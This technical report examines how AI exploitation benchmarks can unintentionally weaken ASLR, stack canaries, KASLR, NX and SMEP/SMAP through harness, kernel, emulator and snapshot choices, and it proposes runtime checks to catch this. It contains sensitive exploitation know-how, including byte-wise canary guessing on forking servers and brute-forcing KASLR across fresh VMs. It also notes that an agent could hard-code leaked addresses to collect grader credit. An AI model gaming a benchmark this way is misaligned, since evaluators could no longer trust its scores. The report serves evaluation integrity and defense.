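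A Linux kernel commit shows how easy it is to confuse a layout that stays the same across restarts with one that is randomized again each time. It describes an attack on Android's media server, which had 8 bits of randomness and could restart every 5 seconds. The commit gives an average of 128 tries, or just over 10 minutes, which is correct if the layout stays the same. If each restart randomized the layout again, the average would be 256 tries, or about 21 minutes.

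Forking makes a much bigger difference to canaries. If an overflow can replace the canary one byte at a time, the attacker can guess each byte in turn and see whether the child crashes. Finding the seven unknown bytes this way takes at most 1,792 tries (7 × 256), compared with up to 72 quadrillion for guessing the whole canary at once. This doesn't work against a program that starts afresh for each connection, because the canary changes each time.

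Wijayadi and colleagues report that Codex had exploited a stack overflow in the original CyberBinGym program. In the hardened version, Codex found a new canary on each connection, so it couldn't work out the value byte by byte. If the researchers had served the same file through a forking server, which reuses one canary across connections, the agent might have succeeded, even with the same kernel settings and compiler options.

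### A second kernel setting, often lowered for sanitizers

Another kernel-wide setting, vm.mmap_rnd_bits, sets the number of random bits in the addresses of libraries and PIE code. For 32-bit programs on a 64-bit kernel, vm.mmap_rnd_compat_bits sets it instead. Ordinary containers share both settings with the host, as they do randomize_va_space.

Each processor family has a minimum and a maximum number of random bits. On Intel-type processors, the range is 28 to 32 bits for 64-bit programs and 8 to 16 for 32-bit programs. On 64-bit Arm, the minimum can be as low as 18.

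Engineers often lower the number of random bits on build machines because high values break sanitizers, which are tools that check a program for memory errors and similar bugs as it runs. A sanitizer stores information about the program's memory in a separate area called shadow memory. It requires the program's own memory to stay within certain ranges, and more random bits can place that memory outside them.

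Andric reported in *ThreadSanitizer* that a routine Ubuntu kernel update had raised the value from 28 to 32. Programs built with ThreadSanitizer, which looks for conflicts between threads, then stopped at startup. Setting the value back to 28 fixed this. James (2024) discussed a similar fault in GCC's version of AddressSanitizer in a GCC bug report. Those crashes were intermittent, as one would expect when the cause is a random address.

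GitHub's build machines moved to 32 bits of ASLR entropy in March 2024, according to a patch message that Conole (2024) answered. The patch adds a build step to the networking library DPDK, which DPDK (2024) names "Reduce ASLR entropy". Apache's *CI* change also reduces the entropy for the Apache web server's builds, but calls this a workaround. In *ci*, real-or-random (2024) proposed putting the command that reduces entropy in a shared script that runs a cryptography library's Docker jobs.

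On an x86-64 machine, lowering the randomization from 32 bits to 28 is a mild loss. It leaves one sixteenth as many positions, but 28 bits was Ubuntu's default until 2024 and is the minimum the kernel allows. On an Arm machine, somebody could lower it to 18 bits, and an attacker would then need about 262,000 independent guesses on average. GitHub discards its hosted build machines after each job, whereas a team's own server keeps the lower value at least until it reboots.

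### Sanitizers that restart a program without randomization

Newer sanitizers can turn randomization off themselves when the memory layout is unsuitable. Dang's *Re-exec TSan with no ASLR if memory layout is incompatible on Linux* added this behavior to ThreadSanitizer because it supports only 30 random bits on x86 machines. If the layout is incompatible, ThreadSanitizer sets ADDR_NO_RANDOMIZE and restarts the program. Dang made the same change to DataFlowSanitizer, which tracks how data moves through a program.

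AddressSanitizer followed in 2025, restarting programs without ASLR if needed. LLVM's *[asan] Re-exec without ASLR if needed on 32-bit Linux (#131975)* explains that 16 random bits can use up about 256 MB of a 32-bit program's address space, which may leave no room for the 512 MB of shadow memory that a large program needs. Mayer (2025), in *[compiler-rt] [asan] Re-exec without ASLR if needed on 64-bit Linux (PR #132682)*, approved a similar change for 64-bit programs.

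The program restarts with fixed addresses only when the first layout doesn't fit, so the same program can have random addresses on one start and fixed ones on the next. LLVM's code warns about this only if the user has asked for more detailed messages. The code also stops the program if it can't set the flag that turns randomization off. Docker's default filter blocks the call that sets this flag, so a program that needs the restart fails visibly in an ordinary container. Removing the filter lets the restart succeed, which turns randomization off.

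A program built with AddressSanitizer is an unlikely exploitation target, because the sanitizer would usually stop it at the memory error. CyberBinGym's tasks come from fuzzing projects whose builds often include sanitizers, but Wijayadi and colleagues removed the sanitizers from the programs that agents attack and kept separate sanitized builds for checking crashes. A target is more likely to lose randomization by accident when its launcher was built with a sanitizer. If the launcher restarts itself without randomization and then starts the target, the target inherits the flag that disables randomization.

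### Large libraries on 2 MB boundaries

*ASLRn’t* (Miller, 2024) reports that more of a library's address stayed constant than it should. Across 1,000 runs of a small program, the last 21 bits of the C library's starting address were always zero, compared with only the last 12 for the much smaller dynamic loader.

A library's starting address normally ends in 12 zero bits, because Linux manages memory in 4 KiB pages and every library starts at the beginning of a page. Processors also support 2 MB pages, which can make large files faster to use, but these must start at multiples of 2 MB, so their addresses end in 21 zero bits. Since version 5.18, Linux has placed files of 2 MB or more at these boundaries on several common file systems, including ext4, xfs and btrfs. Ubuntu 22.04's C library is 2.2 MB, just large enough to be affected. In a 64-bit program, the nine extra zero bits reduce the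 entropy of the library's address from 28 bits to 19.

A 32-bit program had only 8 random bits, and the alignment removed all of them. On Miller's machine, the 32-bit C library loaded at 0xf7c00000 on every run.

The constant bits also help an attacker who overwrites only part of an address, as some agents did in ExploitGym. The last two bytes of an address inside a large library no longer vary, so an attacker who overwrites only those bytes may not have to guess anything.

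According to a report on Launchpad, Ubuntu's bug tracker, the developers considered undoing the alignment or exempting 32-bit programs from it, but instead raised the number of random bits from 28 to 32 for 64-bit programs and from 8 to 16 for 32-bit ones. The increase gives an aligned library 23 random bits in a 64-bit program and 7 in a 32-bit one. It also broke ThreadSanitizer, and an engineer who lowers vm.mmap_rnd_bits to 28 for a sanitizer takes the 64-bit library back to 19 bits.

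Linux stopped forcing the alignment on 32-bit programs in version 6.8, and Debian's *CVE-2024-26621* page also lists the fix in 6.1.81. In *ASLRn't is still alive and well on x86 kernels, despite CVE-2024-26621 patch*, Dormann (2024) found that the fix worked for 32-bit programs on 64-bit kernels but not on 32-bit x86 kernels. The patch checked for a configuration name that those kernels don't use, and Linux later received a second fix.

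None of this restored the nine bits for 64-bit programs. In the discussion that includes Biesheuvel (2024), *Limited/Broken functionality of ASLR for Libs >= 2MB*, a memory-management developer welcomed keeping the alignment on 64-bit systems only. The Linux kernel briefly had a build option for the maximum number of random bits, but Linus Torvalds removed it, while wondering whether the kernel was too eager to use large pages. Dormann estimated that the library had dropped from about 29 bits of randomness to 20 and thought 20 was arguably fine.

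Docker normally keeps a container's files on a layered file system called overlayfs, which isn't on Miller's list. The same library's load address might therefore have different entropy in a container than on its host, so measuring it on the host wouldn't establish what it is in the container.

### Old programs on new kernels

Krause (2024), in *Toolchain Necromancy*, investigated Miller's finding and identified another cause, which affects even very small programs. For many years, the standard Linux linker marked x86-64 programs and libraries as needing 2 MB alignment. The mark had no effect until Linux 5.10 began to follow it for programs and glibc 2.35 began to follow it for libraries. On Debian, files built on version 9 or earlier have the problem unless someone has rebuilt them since.

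This could easily affect tests of historical vulnerabilities. An old container image brings its own glibc, which ignores the mark, but runs on the host's newer kernel, which applies it. The code of an old PIE program could then have 19 bits of entropy instead of 28. CyberBinGym needed environments as old as Ubuntu 16.04 for some programs. If it used that release's linker for any of its hardened PIE targets, those targets could have lost nine bits of entropy.

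This weakness is visible in the file's headers, which show an alignment of 0x200000. Krause wrote a script that searches a folder for such files. Rebuilding them with a newer linker fixes the weakness.

### Unlimited stack size

A launch script may contain `ulimit -s unlimited`, usually because some program needs a large stack. The command removes the limit on stack size, and child processes inherit the setting. For these processes, Linux traditionally used the older memory layout, also selected by `ADDR_COMPAT_LAYOUT`, in which libraries start lower and fill memory upward.

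Whether this still happens depends on the processor and the kernel version. The Linux kernel's newer code for Intel-type processors checks only the personality flag and a kernel-wide switch, vm.legacy_va_layout, and ignores the stack limit. The code for 64-bit Arm still checks the limit.

Current kernels add a random offset to the older layout too, so it isn't necessarily less random. The serious case was 32-bit programs on x86 kernels before version 4.6, where the older layout had no random offset for libraries. On a modern host, an unlimited stack is a reason to check the target's addresses, but it is weak evidence that they are predictable.

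### What the measurements show

Binosi and colleagues started a test program about 4 million times on each of two Linux kernels, one from before the alignment change and one from after it. Both tests used Ubuntu 22.04 with randomize_va_space set to 2.

| Part of the program | Linux 5.17.15, bits | Linux 6.4.9, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Main stack | 30.8 | 30.8 |
| Program code (PIE) | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| Library under 2 MB | 28.8 | 28.9 |
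| Library over 2 MB | 28.8 | 19.0 |
| Stack of a second thread | 19.0 | 19.0 |

The values near 29 are probably a little high, because the program's code appeared only within a range of 2^28 pages, which allows at most 28 bits. Estimating so many positions from 4 million samples could produce an error of this size. The drop to 19 bits is far too large to be an estimation error, and it matches what Miller and Dormann found.

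These figures assume that the attacker knows no addresses. Binosi and colleagues also found only 13 bits of entropy in the distance between a program's code and its heap, so an attacker who learned a heap address would have 8,192 possible positions to try for the code. *Linux Internals*, which describes a newer kernel, gives 18 bits for the same distance.

macOS and Windows did worse where it matters most. Program code had about 12 bits on a Mac with an Arm processor and 17 on Windows 11, and both systems choose library addresses only when the computer boots. That doesn't affect Linux containers on those computers, which run under a Linux kernel in a virtual machine.

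To check the 19-bit figure, Binosi and colleagues attacked an old flaw in sudo on the newer kernel, making a new guess at the C library's address each time. With 19 bits, an attack should take an average of 524,288 guesses. Over 500 successful attacks, the average was 555,765 guesses, or about 33 minutes. With eight attacks running at once, the first success came after about 4 minutes.

AI agents get well over half an hour. Codex spent an average of 2.13 hours on each CyberBinGym task. If an agent guessed 300 times per second for that long, it would have a 99% chance of finding a 19-bit address and a 0.9% chance of finding a 28-bit one. A network service that starts a new program for every connection may well be slower, but even at 30 tries per second the chances would be 36% and 0.09%.

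## Virtual machines and sandbox kernels

A virtual machine has its own kernel, called the guest kernel, which loads the programs inside it. The host's randomize_va_space and vm.mmap_rnd_bits therefore have no effect on those programs. The guest kernel and the software that creates the machine have their own settings, some of which default to weaker protection than an ordinary server has.

The guest's randomize_va_space starts at 1 or 2, depending on a build option, unless the boot option norandmaps sets it to 0, according to Ubuntu's documentation. A team that compiles a small kernel for its test machines chooses between 1 and 2 itself, perhaps without noticing. With a value of 1, the heap gets no random offset of its own.

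Some guests don't run Linux. OSv, for example, is a unikernel, a minimal system in which the kernel and a single application share one address space. In *Hardening the OSv Unikernel with Efficient Address Randomization*, Wollman and Hastings (2026) found that OSv used largely the same addresses in every instance, and they modified it to randomize the application's base address and the threads' stacks. A target moved from a container to an unmodified OSv machine would lose most of its randomization, whatever the host's settings.

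### ExploitGym's kernel tasks

The target in 193 of ExploitGym's tasks is the Linux kernel. Wang and colleagues took the bugs from kernelCTF, a Google program that collects working kernel exploits, and from syzbot, which finds kernel bugs by fuzzing. QEMU runs a separate virtual machine for each connection from an agent, using KVM, a Linux feature that lets guest code run directly on the host's processor. Unlike in user-mode emulation, a complete guest kernel loads the programs.

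The agent's process runs in a sandbox inside the machine, and the flag is on a disk device that the process can't open. To read the flag, the agent has to gain privileges in the kernel itself. Becoming root in a user namespace isn't enough, because that gives an ordinary user administrator powers over only a private part of the system.

The researchers can switch two defenses on or off. One restricts user namespaces, which otherwise let an attacker reach more of the kernel's code. The other, kernel address randomization (KASLR), puts the kernel at a random address at each boot. The boot option nokaslr turns KASLR off but doesn't affect the addresses of ordinary programs, which norandmaps controls. Leaving nokaslr out doesn't guarantee that KASLR is on.

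### How a fast boot skips KASLR

Linux has had KASLR since 2014 and has turned it on by default since version 4.12, from 2017. Distributions usually ship the kernel as a compressed file called a bzImage, which also contains a small program, the bootstrap loader. Holmes, Waterman and Williams (2022), in *KASLR in the age of MicroVMs*, describe how such a file boots in a virtual machine:

1. The monitor, the software that runs the virtual machine, copies the bzImage into the guest's memory and starts the loader.
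2. The loader decompresses the kernel.
3. The loader picks a random offset for the kernel's addresses.
4. The loader goes through a list of the places where the kernel's code contains addresses and adjusts each one to match.
5. The loader jumps to the kernel.

Some monitors save time by loading an uncompressed kernel, called a vmlinux, and jumping straight into it. This skips the loader that would otherwise pick an offset, so the kernel runs at its default address. Firecracker, Amazon's monitor for small, fast-starting "microVMs", worked this way in the version Holmes and colleagues studied. QEMU and Cloud Hypervisor can also boot a kernel directly. Holmes and colleagues suggest that the developers were "perhaps carried away" in removing slow steps.

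With the kernel file already in the host's memory, direct boot in Firecracker was 20% to 36% faster, depending on the kernel. But a kernel booted this way can load at the same address every time, even if its build configuration includes KASLR and its boot options don't include nokaslr. An engineer who checks both settings will wrongly conclude that KASLR is on, much as checksec misleads people about PIE programs.

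Wang and colleagues don't say whether ExploitGym's harness gave QEMU a compressed or an uncompressed kernel. If the kernel was uncompressed, the nokaslr option would make no difference, and runs with KASLR "on" would be as easy in this respect as runs with it off. The agent could also look up the kernel's addresses in advance, because it receives a copy of the kernel image.

They do report that some agents got past KASLR with side-channel leaks, which reveal addresses indirectly, for example through timing. This is weak evidence that KASLR was on in those runs. An agent that didn't find the nokaslr option in the launch script might have included the leak as a precaution, and the leak could have worked just as well on a kernel loaded at its default address.

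KASLR slows booting too little to justify leaving it out. Holmes and colleagues built a version of Firecracker in which the monitor chooses a random offset for the kernel and adjusts the addresses before the guest starts. The change took fewer than 200 lines of code, provided the same entropy as Linux's own method and added about 2 milliseconds, or 4%, to the average boot. The monitor needs one extra file, a list of the places to adjust, which Linux's build tools already produce.

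That version was a prototype. Two years later, *severifast* (2024) still described microVM monitors as loading an uncompressed kernel directly. Newer releases may differ, so evaluators should compare the kernel's address across several boots of the monitor they use.

Skipping KASLR doesn't weaken a test that targets an ordinary program in the guest, as long as the agent has no way to attack the kernel. The guest kernel still randomizes the program's addresses when the program starts.

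### When a wrong guess costs only a reboot

KASLR has much less entropy than the randomization of ordinary programs. On x86-64 processors, the kernel starts at a multiple of 2 MiB within a 1 GiB range, which allows at most 512 positions, or 9 bits of entropy. *AVX Timing Side-Channel Attacks against Address Space Layout Randomization* (2023) still considers guessing practically infeasible, because wrong guesses often crash the kernel.

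A crash on a company's server interrupts the service and attracts attention, but in a test that supplies a new virtual machine for each connection, the agent loses only the time it takes to reconnect. ExploitGym's main experiments gave agents two hours per task. If a script needed 10 seconds to get a fresh machine and try one address, it could make 720 independent guesses in that time, with about a 76% chance that at least one was right. At 30 seconds per try, the chance would be about 37%.

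These figures assume that the exploit needs only the kernel's address and that the harness doesn't limit connections. Wang and colleagues don't mention any agents that guessed the address, but a test like this can make KASLR look weaker than it is in practice, even when KASLR works as designed. Limiting the number of crashes would make the test more like a real attack.

### Processor models without SMEP and SMAP

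Two processor features, SMEP and SMAP, also protect the kernel. SMEP stops the kernel from running code in memory that belongs to ordinary programs, and SMAP stops it from reading or writing that memory except where the kernel's developers have allowed it. Holmes and colleagues say that these features, together with a rule against writable code, have nearly ended attacks that get the kernel to run code supplied by a program.

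Without SMEP, an attacker who can redirect kernel execution can point it at code in their own program, so they may not need to know any kernel addresses. This can also make KASLR less useful.

A guest kernel can use only the features that its virtual processor reports. If the launch command has no -cpu option, QEMU uses the qemu64 model for 64-bit guests and qemu32 for 32-bit ones, according to QEMU's *Recommendations for KVM CPU model configuration on x86 hosts*. These defaults are designed to run on any host, so they offer few features. The same page says their use is "strongly discouraged" because they leave guests open to various hardware flaws, but it doesn't mention SMEP or SMAP. The table follows the feature lists in an older revision of QEMU's *target/i386/cpu.c*.

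| Virtual processor | NX | SMEP | SMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| qemu64, the default for 64-bit guests | Yes | No | No |
| qemu32, the default for 32-bit guests | No | No | No |
| kvm64 | Yes | No | No |
| Nehalem (2008) | Yes | No | No |
| KnightsMill | Yes | Yes | No |
| Skylake-Server (2016) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Icelake-Server | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A recent server almost certainly has both features, and an engineer who lists the host's processor features will find them, but the guest may have neither. The qemu32 processor model affects ordinary programs too, because a guest without NX can't enforce a target's request for a non-executable stack.

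QEMU recommends host passthrough ("-cpu host"), which gives the guest nearly the same features as the real processor. Passthrough isn't suitable for moving running machines between hosts with different processors, so operators with mixed hardware need a named model. QEMU advises them to choose the newest one that works on all their hosts. An operator who picks kvm64 instead, because it works almost everywhere, will have guests without SMEP or SMAP unless the launch command adds them individually.

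Wang and colleagues don't name the processor model for their kernel tasks. If the processor lacked SMEP, exploits would have been easier in the runs with KASLR and in those without it. The difference between the two sets of runs would then probably have understated how much KASLR helps on a real server.

### Many test runs from one snapshot

A harness can boot one virtual machine, save its memory as a snapshot and start each run from a copy, instead of booting a machine every time. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) explains that cloud providers do this because start-up code causes most of the delay when a service starts from scratch.

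Each copy of a saved virtual machine resumes exactly where the original stopped, according to Firecracker's *random for clones*. So any random values already in the guest's memory are the same in every copy. The guidance is mainly about random numbers used for cryptography, but the same reasoning applies to randomized addresses and stack canaries.

| What the guest chose | When it chose | In copies of one snapshot |
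|---|---|---|
| The kernel's address | At boot | The same |
| Addresses and canary of a program already running | When the program started, before the snapshot | The same |
| Addresses and canary of a program started later | After the copy resumed | Different |

The last row differs because Linux mixes fresh information, such as timer data, into the random bytes it produces, so copies of one snapshot get different bytes when they request new ones from the kernel. Programs that store their own randomness can still produce the same values in different copies, as Firecracker's *Entropy for Clones* warns. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, therefore supplies a patched version of the cryptography library OpenSSL for use with snapshots. One version of Firecracker's documentation gave "replayable randomness" as a reason its snapshot feature was still a preview.

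The guest system in a virtual machine can now detect that it has been copied. UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* describes a 128-bit identifier that changes whenever somebody clones a machine or restores an earlier state. Linux uses it to reseed its random-number generator, but other parts of the kernel and ordinary programs lack a proper way to respond, according to FOSDEM's *#snapsafety*, the summary of a conference talk. Reseeding affects only random values chosen later, so a program that is already running keeps the same memory addresses and canary.

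Restoring a snapshot can make a test easier without any visible fault. Suppose a harness takes its snapshot after the target has started, so that the target is ready as soon as the agent connects. The agent learns an address or the canary, crashes the target and requests a reset. The restored copy has the same values, so the agent can use what it learned. The agent can also guess a value and rule out each wrong guess, as with a forking server. For KASLR, this would take at most 512 tries, and about 256 on average.

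The runs also stop being independent. If the saved layout happens to suit a particular exploit, it does so in every run, for every agent tested on that snapshot. Repeating the test 10 times wouldn't average out the luck, because the layout was randomized only once.

A harness can fix this for an ordinary program by taking the snapshot before the target starts and starting the target separately in each copy. This doesn't work for kernel tasks, because the kernel is already running in any snapshot, so each machine has to boot from scratch. A harness also can't switch KASLR on or off in a restored machine by editing the boot options, because the kernel read them before the snapshot.

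ExploitGym gives each connection its own machine, which is compatible with either approach. Wang and colleagues don't mention snapshots. If every machine boots normally from a compressed kernel, each connection gets a new kernel address.

### gVisor's own kernel

gVisor is container software with a kernel of its own, called the Sentry, which runs as an ordinary program on the host. Its main purpose is to limit a container's access to the host's system calls, as gVisor's security guide explains. This makes it attractive for tests in which an AI agent might try to break out.

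The Sentry intercepts every system call that a program in the container makes. According to gVisor's description of its architecture, it does most of the work itself, including memory management, instead of leaving it to Linux. So "setarch -R" in a gVisor container sends its personality call to the Sentry, and Linux's rules for personality flags don't necessarily apply. Testers also can't tell from the host's randomize_va_space setting how the Sentry arranges the target's memory. Entropy figures measured on ordinary Linux, such as 28 bits for program code, may not hold in gVisor either.

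gVisor publishes a table of the Linux system calls it supports on 64-bit Intel-type processors. It lists 274 of 350 as supported fully or in part, and gVisor's table for 64-bit Arm lists 250 of 294. Evaluators can look up personality there, but should still test the call on their own installation. If the call fails, setarch can't turn randomization off. If it succeeds, the target's addresses may or may not have become fixed, because a system call can return success without doing everything that Linux would do.

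Reading randomize_va_space inside a gVisor container is less informative than reading it under Docker. Developers added the file on April 3, 2026, according to the commit log of gVisor (2026). On earlier versions, a harness that logs the value at each start would probably have recorded an error. On later versions it can record a number, but the file's existence doesn't prove that the Sentry applies the setting when placing a program in memory. A harness that moves from Docker to gVisor therefore needs to compare the target's addresses across several starts, even if its log still shows a 2.

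## Detecting a weakened target while it runs

Starting the target several times and comparing its addresses shows whether they are randomized under Docker, QEMU or gVisor, because this checks the actual addresses rather than a setting that should have randomized them. Many evaluators would try checksec first, but it would pass almost every weakened target described so far.

### What checksec reads

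checksec gets its answers from the program file, as the code of version 1.5 by Klein (2011), *checksec.sh*, shows. It prints "Canary found" if the file mentions __stack_chk_fail, the function that a failed canary check calls. It prints "PIE enabled" if the file's header marks it as position-independent. It prints "NX enabled" unless the stack header, PT_GNU_STACK, explicitly requests an executable stack.

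The NX rule can give the wrong result even for the file itself. This version reports "NX enabled" for an old program with no stack header, although a kernel older than 5.8 would make all of the program's readable memory executable.

The script also has an option for running processes, which prints the value of randomize_va_space, whether the processor supports NX, and a line of results for the process. Most of that line comes from /proc/PID/exe, a link to the program file, so on an ordinary kernel it repeats what checksec would print for the file. The script doesn't read the personality flags or the permissions of the stack and heap. A target started with "setarch -R" would therefore get a clean report, with a kernel setting of 2 and "PIE enabled". For a target under QEMU's user-mode emulation, the link on the host leads to QEMU, so checksec would list QEMU's protections instead of the target's.

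Version 3, the current one, has the same limit. According to its manual (openSUSE, 2026), the process command inspects "the executable of a running process ID". An older manual page, ManKier's *checksec*, describes the command more loosely as checking the security features of a running process, which could easily mislead readers. The checksec project page suggests using the tool on file systems copied from other devices, where there is no running process to examine.

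checksec is still worth running, because a target built without canary checks won't gain them when it starts. It just can't answer the other half of the question.

Security audits often check only the system-wide setting. STIG Viewer's *V 261271* (2026), a US Defense Department rule for a small version of SUSE Linux, has the auditor check only randomize_va_space, the kernel's setting for address randomization. That would catch a host where the setting was left at 0, but not a process weakened by a personality flag or an emulator. The rule also counts an empty answer as a failure, which is worth copying.

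### Checking the right process

The check has to examine the target that the harness started. A new copy started from a shell can have different protections, because the shell may not have inherited the flag that the launch script set. Baeldung's test, which runs ldd twice and compares the library addresses, is a good test of the shell it runs in, but it can pass while the real target has fixed addresses.

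A debugger causes the opposite mistake. If an engineer starts the target in gdb to look at its addresses, gdb turns randomization off, and the engineer may report a fault that the real target doesn't have. Reading the target's files under /proc avoids both problems because it doesn't start anything or change the target.

A harness can also easily read the wrong process's files. The path /proc/self/personality gives the flags of whatever program is reading it. In CyberBinGym, socat starts the victim program, so the harness would need the victim's process ID, not socat's. The harness might also read the files too early, because just after a launch the process may still be running the shell or setarch instead of the target. To avoid this, it can wait until the target accepts a connection, or until /proc/PID/exe points to the expected file.

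According to the Linux manual page *proc_pid_personality(5)*, reading a process's flags from `/proc/pid/personality` requires the same kind of permission as attaching a debugger to it. Ordinary containers may not have that permission, so the simplest method is to read the file as root on the host, using the process ID that `docker top` lists. On Docker Desktop, the host is the Linux virtual machine.

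### A start-up check, in order

The steps below are for an ordinary program that should have every protection on. The first four take almost no time.

1. Read /proc/sys/kernel/randomize_va_space. It should be 2.
2. Read /proc/PID/personality for the target. The value 00040000 means that randomization is off.
3. Read /proc/PID/maps, the list of the target's memory regions. The stack and heap should be readable and writable but not executable.
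4. Compare the processor type in the target's file with the host's, and look at where /proc/PID/exe leads.
5. Restart the target through the harness and compare the addresses of its code, libraries, heap and stack, as well as its canary.
6. Start a harmless program the same way, and have it try to run code from a data area. It should crash.

The personality value combines several flags, so the harness should test each flag separately rather than compare the whole value with zero. A 32-bit target can legitimately have the value 00000008. If it also had fixed addresses, the value would be 00040008, which a script that checks for exactly 00040000 would miss. The harness should also test for READ_IMPLIES_EXEC (00400000) and ADDR_COMPAT_LAYOUT (00200000).

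The memory map shows each region's permissions as letters, and an "x" on the line marked [stack] or [heap] means that NX isn't protecting that region. Executable memory elsewhere isn't always a fault, because JavaScript engines such as V8 generate code while they run. The harness should therefore compare the map with one from a known good start. It should also read the map again at the end of the run, because on older versions of glibc, loading a library partway through can make the stack executable.

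If the fourth step shows that /proc/PID/exe leads to QEMU or Rosetta, the personality file and memory map checked on the host in the previous two steps describe the translator's process, and only the last two steps test the target's protections directly. The harness should check /proc/PID/exe from outside the container, because inside an emulated container QEMU handles the target's system calls and "uname -m" prints the name of the emulated processor.

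### Restarting the target and reading its canary

For the fifth step, the harness has to restart the process that accepts connections. Reconnecting isn't enough, because a forking server gives every connection the same addresses and canary. If the harness normally restores a snapshot, the comparison should use two restored copies, since the agent will also get a restored copy.

Each part of the program needs its own comparison. grsecurity's *paxtest release* gives measurements for 32-bit programs on a Debian machine with Linux 6.6: 19 bits of randomness for the stack, 8 for PIE code and none for shared libraries. An engineer who compared only stack addresses would have concluded that randomization was working. But comparing five libraries adds little to comparing one. Binosi and colleagues explain that Linux places libraries next to each other, or with small gaps, below a single random base,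 so they mostly move together.

To compare canaries, the harness can compare the 16 random bytes that each program receives at start. On an ordinary kernel, root can read these bytes from the target's memory. Under an emulator, it is easier to run a small test program in place of the target and have it print its own bytes. The bytes should differ between starts, even between two starts in the same second, which would have received identical bytes under QEMU versions that seeded them from the clock.

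The records of this step contain the addresses and canary of a live target. The agent is supposed to discover these values itself, so it must not have access to the records.

### Testing NX with a program that should crash

The memory map shows which permissions the target requested and received, but not whether anything enforces them. QEMU before version 7.2 could list a stack as non-executable and still run code from it. The last step checks whether the permissions are enforced.

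A program can check whether the kernel blocks code from running in a data area by copying a function that does nothing into that area and calling it. PaXtest, a set of programs that grsecurity helps to maintain, does this for the stack, the heap and several other areas. On the 64-bit Debian machine, the kernel stopped every attempt, and PaXtest printed "Killed" for each.

PaXtest also printed "Vulnerable" many times on that machine, even though nothing was wrong with it. In most of those tests, the program first changed the memory's permissions, which ordinary Linux allows. grsecurity includes these tests because it sells a hardened kernel that blocks the change. A few other tests redirected a return address to a function already in the program, which NX doesn't prevent. Those attacks succeeded on the hardened kernel too. Only the tests that try to run code from data memory without first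 changing its permissions are relevant to an evaluator checking for accidental weakening.

The crash could have another cause, so as a control, the program should also run the same function from executable memory, where the call should succeed. Compiler optimization can also make such tests give false results. Before version 0.10.0 of PaXtest, compilers had turned some of its buffer-overflow tests into code that did nothing.

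The test program must be built for the target's processor and started with the harness's own launch script, so that it runs under the same emulator with the same inherited flags. Running it doesn't replace checking the target's memory map, because the target may have an old header or library that the test program lacks.

### How many starts are enough

If two starts give the same address when it should have 28 bits of randomness, the host has almost certainly lost randomization. A healthy system would produce a match in only one of about 268 million pairs of starts. Even if just one host in 10,000 had lost randomization, a match would be about 27,000 times as likely to come from such a host as from coincidence on a healthy one.

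A matching address is weaker evidence of weakened randomization when the address has fewer random bits. On a healthy host, two runs of a 32-bit program with 8 random bits will share an address about once in 256 pairs, so the harness should restart the program again before raising an alarm. Three runs would all share an address by chance about once in 65,536 times.

Two different addresses prove much less than two equal ones. They rule out a completely fixed layout, but a layout with only 8 bits of randomness also gives different addresses in 255 of 256 pairs. Detecting randomization this weak requires starting the target more times.

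With N starts there are N(N−1)/2 pairs to compare, and each pair matches with probability 2^−b. The chance of at least one repeat is about:

1 − exp(−N(N−1)/2^(b+1))

For example, 20 starts make 190 pairs. With 8 random bits in the layout, the exponent is −380/512, or about −0.74, so the chance that at least two starts share a layout is 52%. With 16 bits, reaching the same chance takes about 300 starts.

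| Bits | Chance of a repeat in 20 starts | Starts for an even chance | Starts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52% | 20 | 40 |
| 12 | 4.5% | 76 | 158 |
| 16 | 0.3% | About 300 | About 630 |
| 19 | 0.04% | About 850 | About 1,770 |
| 28 | 0.00007% | About 19,300 | About 40,100 |

The formula assumes that every position is equally likely. Binosi and colleagues found that this isn't always true, and they used Shannon's more general definition of entropy, which gives each position its own probability. Uneven placement makes repeats more common than the formula predicts, so it can only make a weak layout easier to detect by looking for repeats.

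Kernel targets need separate treatment because KASLR provides at most 9 bits of randomness on x86-64. In 20 boots of a healthy virtual machine, the chance that at least two will load the kernel at the same address is about 31%. One repeat is therefore no cause for concern, but three boots in a row at the same address would be, because the odds of that happening by chance are about 1 in 262,000. The evaluator should also check for SMEP and SMAP in the guest's list of processor features, not the host's.

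### Counting the bits that change

Waiting for an address to repeat is a slow way to tell 19 bits of randomness from 28. Doucha (2024), in *Add test for ASLRn't bug*, proposed a faster method for the Linux Test Project, a collection of tests for the kernel. The test finds the largest library that a program loads, records its address 512 times, and counts how many bits of the address ever changed.

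Checking which address bits change between starts takes far fewer than 512 starts. A random bit has the same value on all N starts with probability 2^(1−N), which for 20 starts is about 1 in 524,000. If the library's address has 28 random bits, all of them will almost certainly change within 20 starts. If it has only 19, the other nine will stay at zero every time. With 19 random bits, 20 starts have only a 0.04% chance of producing a repeated address.

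The test's default pass mark of 8 changing bits is too low for this purpose. Doucha warned that the 64-bit version would always pass on kernels with the large-library problem. A strict option compares the count with the kernel's vm.mmap_rnd_bits setting, which usually requires root to read.

A count of changing bits can also greatly overstate entropy. If a faulty system chose between only two addresses that differed in 15 bits, the count would be 15, but the real entropy would be one bit. Checking for repeated addresses would reveal this within three starts, since at least two must share an address. It makes sense to apply both methods to the same list of addresses, which requires no extra starts.

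### ExploitBench's repeated rounds

A benchmark can build repetition into its scoring. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests agents on 41 V8 bugs and gives separate credit for 16 steps toward a full exploit, such as leaking an address or running the attacker's own code. For the steps that involve controlling the program's memory or execution, the grader runs each submission in three rounds and gives credit only if it succeeds in all three.

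An audit of the main runs found 429 submissions with hard-coded addresses, and none of them earned credit. Lee and Brumley conclude that the changes between rounds stopped them.

Requiring an exploit to pass three rounds is very effective against hard-coded addresses as long as there is some randomization. With 8 bits of randomization, a fixed guess at a library's address would pass all three rounds about once in 17 million tries. With none, it would pass every time, and 30 rounds would be no better than three, because repetition only tests whether an exploit works despite existing variation between runs.

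ExploitBench partly avoids this problem because its grader adds some randomness itself. Each round, it picks new test objects, a new offset inside V8's protected memory area, and a new page to which the exploit must redirect the program. These values would change even if the kernel's randomization were off.

Three of the 16 steps depend more directly on the kernel. They give credit for leaking an address from the program, the C library and the stack, and the grader checks only that the submitted number is in the right region. If the addresses are fixed, an agent could find a library address once, hard-code it in its submission, and get credit in every round for defeating ASLR. Exploits that run the attacker's code could also become easier, because they might not need a leak.

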